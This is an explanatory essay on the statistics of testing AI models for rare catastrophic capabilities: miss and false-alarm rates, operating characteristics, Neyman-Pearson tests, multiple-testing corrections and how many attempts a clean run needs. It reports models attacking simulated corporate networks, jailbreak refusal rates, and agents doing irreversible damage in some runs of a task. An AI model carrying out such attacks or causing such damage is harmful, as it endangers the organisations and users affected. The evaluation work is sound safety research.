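# Error control and expected harm in the choice of tests for rare catastrophic AI capabilities

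## What the choice of an evaluation procedure involves

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause harm on a very large scale, such as break into a defended computer network or guide someone through making a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside firms run them too. Every such test will sometimes clear a dangerous model and sometimes stop a harmless one, and two tests of the same capability can differ a good deal in which dangerous models they clear. Choosing between them requires a standard, such as error control or expected harm, and these two standards can favour different tests. Error control requires the rate of mistakes to stay below a set limit whatever the truth about the model. Expected harm weighs each possible mistake by how likely it is and how much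 damage would follow.

### What the tests measure

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes capability evaluations, which test only what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves on its own. "Extreme" here means something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

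An ordinary benchmark also measures what a model can do, but a high score on one need not matter for safety. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington research institute, counts a skill as dangerous only when it weakens a real obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harmful outcome. For example, a good explanation of uranium enrichment doesn't supply centrifuges, so it could help a state that already has the engineers and the plant more than an actor that has neither.

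*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers at Google DeepMind assemble a suite of tasks that stand in for the dangerous capability and set a score that corresponds to the level at which misuse becomes possible. If the model stays below that score, the developer can cite the result as the main evidence that the model lacks the capability and needs no special protections.

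### A current example

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the task. The model starts on a machine that can reach the network, but it has no login for the network. It succeeds if it recovers the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the administrator account that controls the research systems. AISI planted no route to that account, so the model has to find one.

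Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

It would be easy to read those numbers as a fact about the models alone. They are also a fact about the test. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and put no human defenders on the network, and it disabled one Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. A router error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. All of that made success easier. Against it, AISI noted that better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human steering the model could have improved the results, and it asked readers to take them as "a floor, not a ceiling", in the words that The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack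 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reproduces. These are compatible, I'd-be-surprised-otherwise claims about different things: 

the floor concerns how well the models can do on this range, while the easy conditions limit what the result says about a real company. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned, as Help Net Security reports, against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British business networks unaided.

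An evaluation procedure is the full plan behind such a result. It specifies what the testers try, how many times they try it, how hard they work to draw the capability out, and which results count as a pass. Passing a model here means clearing it, so a safety evaluator would flag a model that solves Zero Energy, even though the model did well at the task.

### The decision and the two errors

Shevlane and colleagues write that after a worrying result, a developer can hold the model back or release it on changed terms. If there is no worrying result, the developer releases the model as planned. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with added safeguards, and its *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on attempts to trick the model into cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing procedures requires only two outcomes: the procedure passes the model, or it flags the model and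 the developer then holds it back or adds safeguards.

An evaluation procedure can miss, passing a model that has the dangerous capability, or raise a false alarm, flagging a model that lacks it. False alarms waste time and money, and they keep a useful product from people who would have done no harm with it. A miss puts the capability within reach of anyone who wants it, and the passing result makes the model look safe. Shevlane and colleagues warn that too much faith in evaluations could lead developers to release risky models under a false sense of security.

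Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the imbalance as the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and works through an example in which a regulator sets this ratio at 100. That is a sensible start, but a single ratio treats every unsafe deployment as equally harmful, whether the model helps criminals write phishing emails or helps someone start a pandemic.

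### Why "Type I error" is ambiguous

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. These names are confusing here because which error is the miss depends on which claim the tester chose as the null hypothesis.

Kaur takes "the risk is acceptable" as the null hypothesis. Rejecting it wrongly means flagging a safe model, so a Type I error is a false alarm. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a study of tests in which an unreliable automated judge scores the model's answers, uses the opposite convention, so a Type I error there means certifying an unsafe model, which is a miss. In one of its experiments, the judge's true positive rate stayed at 95% while its false positive rate rose from 5% to 70% or more. The procedure kept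 misses (Type I errors) below 5% throughout, but false alarms (Type II errors) increased as the judge got worse.

A developer could achieve a Type I error rate of zero by passing every model it tests if its null hypothesis is "the model is safe", or by flagging every model if its null hypothesis is "the model is dangerous". The terms "miss" and "false alarm" avoid this ambiguity because they mean the same thing under either null hypothesis. The choice of null hypothesis also matters when a test is weak. Ten minutes of cursory probing will rarely reject either hypothesis, so the model is released if testers presumed it safe and withheld if they presumed it dangerous.

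### Two senses of "rare"

People call a catastrophic capability rare either because a model has it but seldom manages to use it, or because few models have it at all.

The capability rate, written *p*, is the probability that a model succeeds at the dangerous task in one independent attempt under the test's conditions. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and had completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. If its true rate was 0.3, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and ten attempts would all fail about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Making more attempts is therefore the obvious way to detect a capability with a low rate.

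They do not change how rare capable models are. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish that simulation, so before the test a reasonable person would have given any particular model low odds of finishing it. Those odds are the prior, the probability assigned to each possible state of the model before testing. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, with 3 successes in 10 attempts according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

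In both of those cases the capability was uncommon among models and unreliable in the model that had it. Only two models are known to have solved Zero Energy, but they did so reliably, in all 23 completed runs.

It can be impossible to tell from a string of failures whether a model lacks a capability or has it but rarely succeeds. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, reports success on 39% of the firm's "Hard" hacking challenges for GPT-6 Astra and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while neither model solved an "Elite" one. Perhaps neither model can, or perhaps one of them would succeed once in several hundred tries.

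### The operating characteristic

Factory inspectors faced a version of this problem because they could not test every item in a shipment, so they tested a sample. A sampling plan of the kind described in *Attribute Sampling Plans* specifies the sample size and the maximum number of defective items the sample may contain for the buyer to accept the shipment. The plan's operating characteristic gives the probability of acceptance for each possible share of defective items in the shipment.

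Minitab's *What is an operating characteristic (OC) curve?* describes an inspector who samples 52 pens from a shipment of 5,000. The plan accepts the shipment with probability 0.957 if 1.5% of the pens are defective, and with probability 0.097 if 10% are. These figures fit a plan that allows up to two defective pens in the sample. Inspectors call the risk of rejecting a good lot the producer's risk, which corresponds to a false alarm, and the risk of accepting a bad lot the consumer's risk, which corresponds to a miss. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* treats the curve as a way to balance these two risks against the cost of testing.

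For an AI model, the capability rate takes the place of the share of defective pens. Take a procedure that makes *n* independent attempts and passes the model only if none succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so the procedure passes the model with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Kaur has calculated this for a range of rates and test sizes:

| Capability rate *p* | 250 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
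|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Each column gives the operating characteristic of one procedure. Whether an entry is a miss rate depends on where somebody has drawn the line between safe and dangerous, which mathematics alone cannot determine. The 250-attempt procedure passes a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts 97.5% of the time. This is a miss rate if such a model counts as dangerous, but if the line is at 1 in 1,000, it is the rate at which the procedure correctly passes a safe model.

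The rule for passing matters as much as the number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 59.4% chance of passing a 520-attempt test if no successes are allowed. If evaluators dismiss a single success as a fluke, that chance rises to about 90%.

### Three procedures to compare

Models differ in how much damage they could do as well as in their capability rate. An example with three possible states is enough to include this difference. Its numbers are invented.

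A model is safe with probability 0.90, of limited danger with probability 0.09, and catastrophic with probability 0.01. Releasing a safe model does no harm, releasing one of limited danger does 1 unit of harm, and releasing a catastrophic one does 1,000. The unit is arbitrary, and only the ratio of the two harms matters. The developer can use procedure A, B or C, and the lower rows of the table give the probability that each procedure passes a model in each state.

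| | Safe | Limited danger | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Harm if released | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Procedure A passes the model | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Procedure B passes the model | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Procedure C passes the model | 90% | 1% | 60% |

Each of the three lower rows gives a procedure's operating characteristic at three points instead of as a full curve. The entries in the two dangerous columns are miss rates. Each entry in the safe column is 90%, which means a false alarm rate of 10%. The false alarm rate is held equal so that the procedures differ only in their miss rates.

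Test B could spend most of its budget on the worst thing a model might do and test for the rest a little less carefully. Test C could be a large battery of moderately hard tasks that is very good at catching ordinary misuse but has hardly any tasks difficult enough to expose a catastrophic capability. Test A is equally good at detecting ordinary misuse and catastrophic capabilities.

Out of 1,000 models, 900 would be safe, 90 of limited danger and 10 catastrophic. Any of the three procedures would raise about 90 false alarms. Because so few models are dangerous, roughly half of those it flagged would be harmless. A developer who has seen several false alarms may be tempted to discount the next alarm.

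For models of limited danger, C has the lowest miss rate, followed by A and then B. The order is reversed for catastrophic models.

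## Error control: a limit on the miss rate in repeated use

Anyone choosing among A, B and C must therefore decide which dangerous state to judge them by. Under error control, that is the state with the highest miss rate.

Write D for the set of dangerous states a model could be in, and P(pass | θ) for the probability that a procedure passes a model in state θ. The procedure satisfies error control at level α if

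sup P(pass | θ) ≤ α, over all θ in D.

"Sup" stands for supremum, which for a short list of states is the largest entry. The limit α is a number chosen in advance, often 5%.

With a 5% limit, only A qualifies. B fails because it passes 10% of models of limited danger, and C fails because it passes 60% of catastrophic ones. B's catastrophic miss rate is fifty times lower than A's, but this doesn't affect the result because the calculation uses neither the priors nor the harms. With a 10% limit, both A and B qualify, and error control gives no reason to prefer either because their false alarm rates are equal. With a 1% limit, no test qualifies, so the developer has to build a better one or hold the model back.

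The capability rate can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are usually many more than two dangerous states. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat ruling out a capability as showing that its rate lies below a threshold *p*₀, so every rate at or above *p*₀ counts as dangerous. Models with higher rates are easier to catch, so among dangerous models the miss rate is highest at exactly *p*₀, and a test that keeps it under α there also keeps it under α at every higher rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this standard to published evaluations and found that several well-known reports of an absent capability rested on too little testing for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

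The truth can also include unknowns that are of no interest in themselves. In *Constructing Ensembles of Pseudo-Experiments*, Demortier considers a search for a new particle that finds 12 candidate events when a separate measurement predicts 5.7 from background processes. The probability of such an excess by chance depends on the true background, and ranges from about 0.5% to 1.2% as the assumed background varies. Demortier's remedy is to report the largest value, which is valid whatever the true background is. A tester who relies on an automated judge could do the same with the judge's unknown error rate.

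### Neyman and Pearson's rules of behaviour

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the mathematics for this approach. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep people from being wrong too often over a long run of cases, rather than trying to learn from a test whether one particular hypothesis is true. For example, a rule might reject no more than one in a hundred true hypotheses.

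Any such rule can still make two kinds of error. Neyman and Pearson compared balancing them to the old problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals. Neyman and Pearson left that balance to the investigator, so their theory doesn't determine α.

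Once somebody has fixed α, the Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the best test between two fully specified hypotheses. If the null hypothesis is "the model is dangerous", α limits misses, and the best test is the one with the fewest false alarms within that limit. It divides the probability of the test result if the model is dangerous by its probability if the model is safe, and passes the model when this ratio is at or below a cutoff chosen to give the miss rate α.

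To prove this, suppose a rival rule has the same miss rate but passes the model on a different set of results. Because the miss rates are equal, the results that pass only under the lemma's rule have the same total probability if the model is dangerous as those that pass only under the rival. The first group all have ratios at or below the cutoff, and the second all have ratios above it. The first group is therefore at least as probable as the second if the model is safe, so the rival can't pass safe models more often.

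In an invented example, a dangerous model succeeds in 1 attempt in 10, a safe one succeeds in 1 in 100, and the testers make 50 attempts. Each extra success multiplies the ratio by 11, so the best rule is to pass models with few successes. Allowing at most one success gives a miss rate of 3.4% and a false alarm rate of about 9%. A tester who looked at only the first 32 attempts and passed models that failed all of them would also miss 3.4% of dangerous models, but would raise false alarms on more than 27% of safe ones.

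In this example a cutoff on the number of successes is best against every safe rate, not only 1 in 100. Neyman and Pearson pointed out that in such cases even exact prior probabilities for the alternatives, here the various safe states, could not improve the test once α is fixed. Someone deciding how low to set α might still want to know how likely danger is. The lemma also compares only ways of reading one set of results. A, B and C collect different results and there are two dangerous states, so it doesn't establish which of them to choose.

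### Cox and Hinkley's two principles

In their textbook *Theoretical Statistics* (1974), David Cox and David Hinkley distinguished a strong repeated sampling principle from a weak one. Under the strong principle, statisticians should judge a procedure by how it would behave if it were repeated many times under the same conditions. The weak principle only rules out procedures that, for some possible parameter values, would give misleading conclusions in most of those repetitions.

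C violates even the weak principle, because it clears 60% of catastrophic models. B satisfies the weak principle and still fails a 5% limit.

A procedure can also violate the weak principle because of how its users decide when to stop testing. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, discusses a researcher who wants to know whether an average differs from zero and keeps adding data until the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if the true average is zero, the researcher will eventually get a significant result with probability 1. A developer could do something similar by rerunning a safety test until the model passes. If each run has a 5% chance of passing a dangerous model and the runs are independent, the model has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 runs.

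The stopping rule is therefore part of the procedure. Demortier gives the case of a physicist who counts 68 events where he expected 50. The probability of an excess that large by chance is 0.89%, which meets a 1% limit if he planned to collect only one sample. If he would have collected a second sample had the first disappointed him, each look at the data has to meet a limit of 0.67% to keep the overall error rate at 1%, and his result fails. Demortier finds it ironic that a method built on an objective definition of probability gives answers that depend on what the experimenter was thinking, when Bayesian answers generally don't.

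Stopping early is fine if the plan allows for it from the start. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe a sequential test that checks results as they arrive. When the model lacks the capability, this test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantee.

### Real problems and imagined repetitions

Berger (2022), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, separates two often-confused views of what the repetitions are. Empirical frequentism requires a method's reported accuracy to match its actual accuracy over many real uses on different problems. Berger imagines a program that calculates intervals with a reported confidence of 90%. If only 70% of the intervals turn out to contain the truth, the program was misleading, and he thinks even Bayesians should agree. Procedural frequentism requires only that a method perform well in imagined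 repetitions of a single problem, with the same unknown truth each time.

Berger argues that a Type I error rate has only the procedural kind of meaning. With "the model is dangerous" as the null hypothesis, a 5% rate describes an imaginary series in which every model is dangerous. Real testers see a mixture of dangerous and safe models, and once a model has passed, they want to know how often models that pass turn out to be dangerous. If a fraction π of all tested models are dangerous and the procedure passes safe models with probability *s*, that share is

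πα / (πα + (1 − π)*s*).

For procedure A, α is 5% and *s* is 90%:

| Dangerous models among those tested | Dangerous models among those passed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 33% |

A's miss rate is 5% in every row. Berger makes the same point by varying the test's power, here the probability that it passes a safe model. With equal numbers of dangerous and safe models and a 5% miss rate, 9.1% of passed models are dangerous if the test passes half of the safe ones. If it passes only 5% of the safe ones, half of the passed models are dangerous. So a pass from a test that flags nearly everything isn't necessarily trustworthy.

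Rousseau (2023), in *Discussion of: Four Types of Frequentism*, agrees that the justification for Neyman-Pearson tests is not fully convincing on these terms but disputes Berger's argument. She follows a 1977 paper by Neyman in reading the error rate as a real long-run frequency among the cases where the null hypothesis is true. On this reading, about 5% of all the dangerous models that a regulator ever tests with procedure A will pass, however different those models are. She concedes that nobody can observe in which cases the null hypothesis is true.

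Rousseau's reading seems sufficient for choosing a procedure, though not for describing a result. It supports the claim that the procedure misses at most 1 dangerous model in 20. It doesn't follow that at most 1 in 20 of the cleared models is dangerous, which is the claim that would probably appear in a press release.

Testers who want the empirical guarantee can get it by reporting an upper confidence limit for the capability rate alongside the verdict. Berger shows that ordinary confidence intervals satisfy the empirical principle. If the method has at least 95% coverage at every possible rate, at least 95% of the reported intervals will contain the true rate in the long run, whatever mixture of models is tested. But this is an average over all tests, and coverage could be lower among those that ended in a pass.

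### The case for a limit

Error control is attractive mainly because it needs no prior. The running example assumes that 1% of models are catastrophic, but for a real model the developer and the regulator could easily disagree about that figure by a factor of ten. The developer also has an incentive to choose a low figure. The two can still agree that procedure A has a 5% miss rate without agreeing on the prior.

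Outsiders can also check a limit on the miss rate. Demortier notes that physicists like frequentist confidence statements because experiments can verify them. An auditor could take a model that demonstrably has a capability, put it through the procedure many times and count how often the procedure misses the capability.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports a measurement of this sort for AI agents that sometimes do irreversible damage while carrying out a task. The most capable model in the study did damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task, so a one-run audit would miss the problem about 84% of the time. Because there were only 32 runs, the confidence interval for the damage rate is wide, from 5.3% to 32.8%, which puts the audit's miss rate between 67% and 95%. Even 67% is far above any limit that a regulator would set, and the estimate requires no prior. But measuring a miss rate this way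 requires a dangerous model, so it can't be done for a capability that no model has yet shown.

The guarantee also holds whatever the truth about the model, and people disagree about how much that matters. Gelman (2026), in *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, argues that anyone comparing statistical methods, Bayesian or not, has to look at how they perform over repeated data. But he says in the comments below the post that he doesn't care about worst-case guarantees and would rather check performance at reasonable values of the unknowns, or averaged over them. The worst case might be a state that hardly anyone considers possible, and guarding against it could use up most of a testing budget. However, people who reject a prior do so because they don't trust anyone's judgement of which states are reasonable.

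Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, defends error rates on other grounds. She holds that they serve to prevent misleading inferences in the case at hand, as well as to keep mistakes infrequent over many uses of a method. She judges a claim by how severely it has been tested. In her talk *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, she says that a claim lacks warrant if nobody has done much that would have exposed its flaws.

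Suppose a model passes and the developer claims that it is not catastrophic. If the claim were false, A would have flagged the model 95% of the time, B 99.9% and C only 40%, so a pass from C is poor evidence for the claim. For the claim that the model is not of limited danger, the figures are 95% for A, 90% for B and 99% for C. A test's severity depends on the claim being tested, and B tests "not catastrophic" more severely than A does, even though B fails the 5% limit. Someone who accepts Mayo's argument would therefore want to see the miss rate for each kind of danger, not just the largest.

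### A decision that happens only once

A developer releases a given model once, and a bad enough release might prevent anyone from ever releasing another model. It isn't obvious why a miss rate over many repetitions should matter to the decision to release.

Ronald Fisher raised a related complaint about science in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955). He attacked the phrase "repeated sampling from the same population" and the idea of treating scientific tests as acceptance procedures, like those that factories use on shipments. The second objection has less force here, because a release test is an acceptance procedure in which the developer has to pass the model or flag it. The first is more of a problem, because each new AI model differs from the one before, whereas a factory can draw thousands of pens from one production line.

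Pearson responded in 1947 by interpreting the error rate in terms of imaginary replications of the original test. Rubin (2020), in *Repeated Sampling from the Same Population?*, finds this response incomplete. Imaginary replications make sense only if the tester is sure they would be equivalent, and Rubin argues that researchers by definition don't know enough about their tests and populations to be sure. AI testers, for instance, would have to know whether a second team with different prompting habits would be repeating the same test or running a new one.

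Neyman's reply avoids this difficulty because his long run consists of different real problems. Berger shows mathematically that, for confidence intervals, the average reported confidence can match the average achieved even when the problems differ in type and error rate. A regulator's cyber test of one model and its biology test of another can therefore belong to the same long run. An institute that tests dozens of models, each for several capabilities, has a long run in this sense even though each release happens only once.

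This answers the complaint that the error rate is meaningless, but a 5% miss rate still gives a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of passing at least one of 14 dangerous models. If a single miss could cause irreversible harm, repeated use is a reason to set the limit much lower than 5%. An average over many problems also gives every miss the same weight, even though later successes can't make up for a catastrophe that ends the series.

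A simpler answer is that, even without a long run, procedure A has a 5% chance of passing this model if it is dangerous. A patient who will have an operation only once still has good reason to ask for the surgeon's failure rate. But that rate has to describe the operation the patient will actually have. Cox's example of two measuring instruments, one more precise than the other, shows that an error rate averaged over both can misdescribe the one in use.

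### Testing for many capabilities at once

Testers usually check a model for several capabilities. If they run ten independent tests with a 5% chance of error each, the chance of at least one error is about 40%. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing the limit by the number of tests, so each of the ten must meet a limit of 0.5%. The correction works even if the tests are not independent, because the probability of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities.

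*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) uses a less strict correction, Hochberg's procedure, to certify which sizes of computation a quantum computer can handle. The procedure starts with the weakest result. If that one meets the 5% limit, all the results count. If it doesn't, the next weakest must meet half the limit, the one after that a third, and so on. Two results with error probabilities of 3% and 4% would both pass under Hochberg but fail under Bonferroni, which requires 2.5% for each. However, Hochberg's procedure requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent.

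In AI safety, the effect of a correction depends on the null hypothesis. If the null is "the model has the dangerous capability", wrongly rejecting it is a miss, and a stricter limit on misses makes each capability harder to rule out. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for this case. If the procedure rules out a capability only when no attempt shows it, tightening the limit from 5% to 0.5% requires about 1.8 times as many attempts for each capability.

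A developer may not need this correction. If a flag on any one of the ten capabilities is enough to stop the release, a model with a dangerous biology capability can be released only if the biology test misses it. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many other tests there are. The correction becomes necessary when each result has its own consequence, for example when the developer decides whether to switch off the biology safeguards based on the biology test and the cyber safeguards based on the cyber test. A model with all ten capabilities would then wrongly lose at least one safeguard 40% of the time.

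If the null hypothesis is "no capability", a false rejection is a false alarm, and correcting for multiple tests makes it harder to raise any alarm. This is the usual set-up in uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends making such studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, at the 5% significance level. It warns that strict corrections like Bonferroni can hide real risks. In a study just large enough to meet that recommendation, a Bonferroni correction for ten capabilities would raise the chance of missing that effect from 5% to about 24%, assuming a one-sided test with normally distributed errors.

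*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore favours lenient corrections and asks researchers to publish both the corrected and the uncorrected results. If a study finds no significant effect, researchers who want to claim safety should run an equivalence test. This puts the burden of proof back on them, because they must show that the effect lies within limits they set in advance.

Gelman dislikes the classical corrections because they guard against the case in which every true effect is exactly zero, a case he considers generally irrelevant. It may be more relevant for a weak model that has none of the ten capabilities. Even there, a correction limits how often harmless models set off alarms but does not make the alarms believable. If each capability is present in 1 model in 1,000 and the tests nearly always detect it, Berger's formula implies that about 84% of the models that set off an alarm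 will have set off at least one false alarm, even with a family-wise limit of 5%.

A verified success needs no correction for the number of attempts. Neyman and Pearson mention in a footnote that drawing one black ball from a bag proves that the bag contains a black ball. Likewise, testers who try 10,000 prompts and obtain one working exploit have shown that the model can produce one, and the 9,999 failures don't weaken that finding. Mayo similarly notes that searching more records in a DNA database for a match to a criminal's sample can make the identification more reliable. The number of attempts matters when chance alone could produce the result, such as a difference between two groups of volunteers in an uplift study.

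## What a test run without a dangerous result shows

A clean run, in which every attempt fails, can't settle whether a model has a capability, whereas a single verified success can. Testers can only use a clean run to limit how high the capability rate could plausibly be.

### The upper bound and the rule of three

A model with capability rate *p* has a clean run of *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers pass a model only after a clean run and count any rate of *p* or more as dangerous, this is their highest miss rate, and keeping it at or below α requires

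*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 1% and α at 5%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the testers need 299 attempts. If the capability is ten times rarer, with *p* at 0.1%, they need 2,995 attempts, about ten times as many.

After a clean run, the testers can solve the same inequality for *p* to get an upper bound of 1 − α^(1/*n*). If the true rate were higher than this, the probability of a clean run would have been less than α. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives this formula as the zero-success case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact confidence limit for a proportion. After 520 clean attempts, the 95% upper bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, though the true rate could be far lower or zero.

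The "rule of three" approximates the same calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the 95% bound is roughly 3/*n*, or 0.58% for 520 attempts. Kaur credits the rule to a 1983 paper in a medical journal, in which Hanley and Lippman-Hand asked what can be inferred about a drug from a trial with no side effects.

The test for absence that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose also allows for runs with a few successes, but this requires more attempts. For a 1% threshold and a 5% miss rate, testers who allow one success need 473 attempts instead of 299. The longer test raises fewer false alarms. It flags a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 about 8% of the time, compared with about 26% for the 299-attempt test.

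How low the bound has to be depends on how often people will use the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer would give one a day on average if it received a million queries a day. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million attempts with no harmful answer.

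### Evidence in bits

In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Kaur calculates how much a clean run should change someone's beliefs. Kaur compares the possibility that the rate has some elevated value with the possibility that it is half that value. As in the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one possibility divided by its probability under the other. Kaur expresses its strength in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds.

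If the elevated rate is 0.1%, 520 clean attempts give a likelihood ratio of 0.77, or 0.38 bits of evidence against that rate. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the elevated one a 44% chance, only slightly below the initial 50%. If the elevated rate is 1%, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance falls to 7%.

| Elevated rate | Clean run of 520 attempts | One success in 520 attempts |
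|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits for the lower rate | 0.88 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

Kaur emphasises that at a rate of 1% the clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. That is correct but easy to misread, because at 1% both results favour the lower rate. A model with a rate of 1% should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 attempts, so seeing only one is mildly reassuring. The two results favour opposite conclusions, and the clean run is the stronger evidence, only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean run.

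The same formula gives a rate below which a clean run is nearly worthless at any affordable size. If a tester can make at most *N* independent attempts and wants a clean run to cut the odds of the higher rate to a fraction τ of what they were, the elevated rate has to be at least about

−ln τ / (*N*(1 − *r*)),

where *r* is the lower rate divided by the higher one. With *N* = 100,000 and both τ and *r* at one half, this comes to about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks in categories rarer than this and rely on other kinds of evidence.

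The boundary depends on its inputs, though. A budget of a million attempts would lower it to 1 in 720,000. Comparing the elevated rate with zero would halve it to about 1 in 144,000. That comparison seems natural when the question is whether a capability is absent. A stricter τ would raise the boundary. Kaur derives τ from the prior odds and the harm a miss would cause.

Kaur also compared eight published test suites with these requirements. At a rate of 0.1%, StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, would miss the model 73.1% of the time, and AdvBench, which has 520, would miss it 59.4% of the time. Even the largest suite has only 2,100 prompts, fewer than the 2,995 needed for a 5% miss rate. At a rate of 1%, a 5% miss rate requires 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

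Kaur audited the sample sizes of eight test suites, using assumed harm rates. Two of the suites don't try to draw out harmful behaviour: XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The miss rates, sample sizes and bounds are correct on recalculation, but two statements about them are wrong. Kaur writes in the introduction that current benchmarks are "three orders of magnitude" short for rare categories, but at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a 5% miss rate, AdvBench is short by a factor of about 580 and the largest suite by about 140. A caption also describes a hundredfold difference in evidence between two procedures, but the table lists them at 3.17 and 2.92 bits.

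### What counts as an attempt

These formulas all assume that attempts are independent. But benchmark prompts often come from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next. So 25 rewordings of one question provide less information than 25 different questions.

The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own success rate.

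For a capability rate of 1%, a benchmark of 520 prompts has a miss rate of 0.5% if the prompts are independent. If they are correlated, the estimated miss rate depends on the method used. Treating them as 153 independent prompts gives about 21%, while the beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives about 8%. Both exceed the 5% limit that the benchmark seemed to meet.

Reports can also be unclear about whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were worse than the refusal. The published figures support a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts, but they don't show the share of such responses, which matters more to users.

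Running only a few attempts on each of many prompts can also miss prompts that sometimes produce unsafe answers. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tried 5,694 prompts five times each on two small models, then ran 150 further attempts per prompt. Of the prompts with no unsafe answers in the first five attempts, 16.0% produced one in the further attempts on Qwen 2.5 7B, and 3.8% did on Gemma 3n E4B. The overall share of unsafe answers hardly changed, so five attempts per prompt were enough to estimate the average. For any single prompt, however, five attempts without an unsafe answer only put the rate of unsafe answers below 45%.

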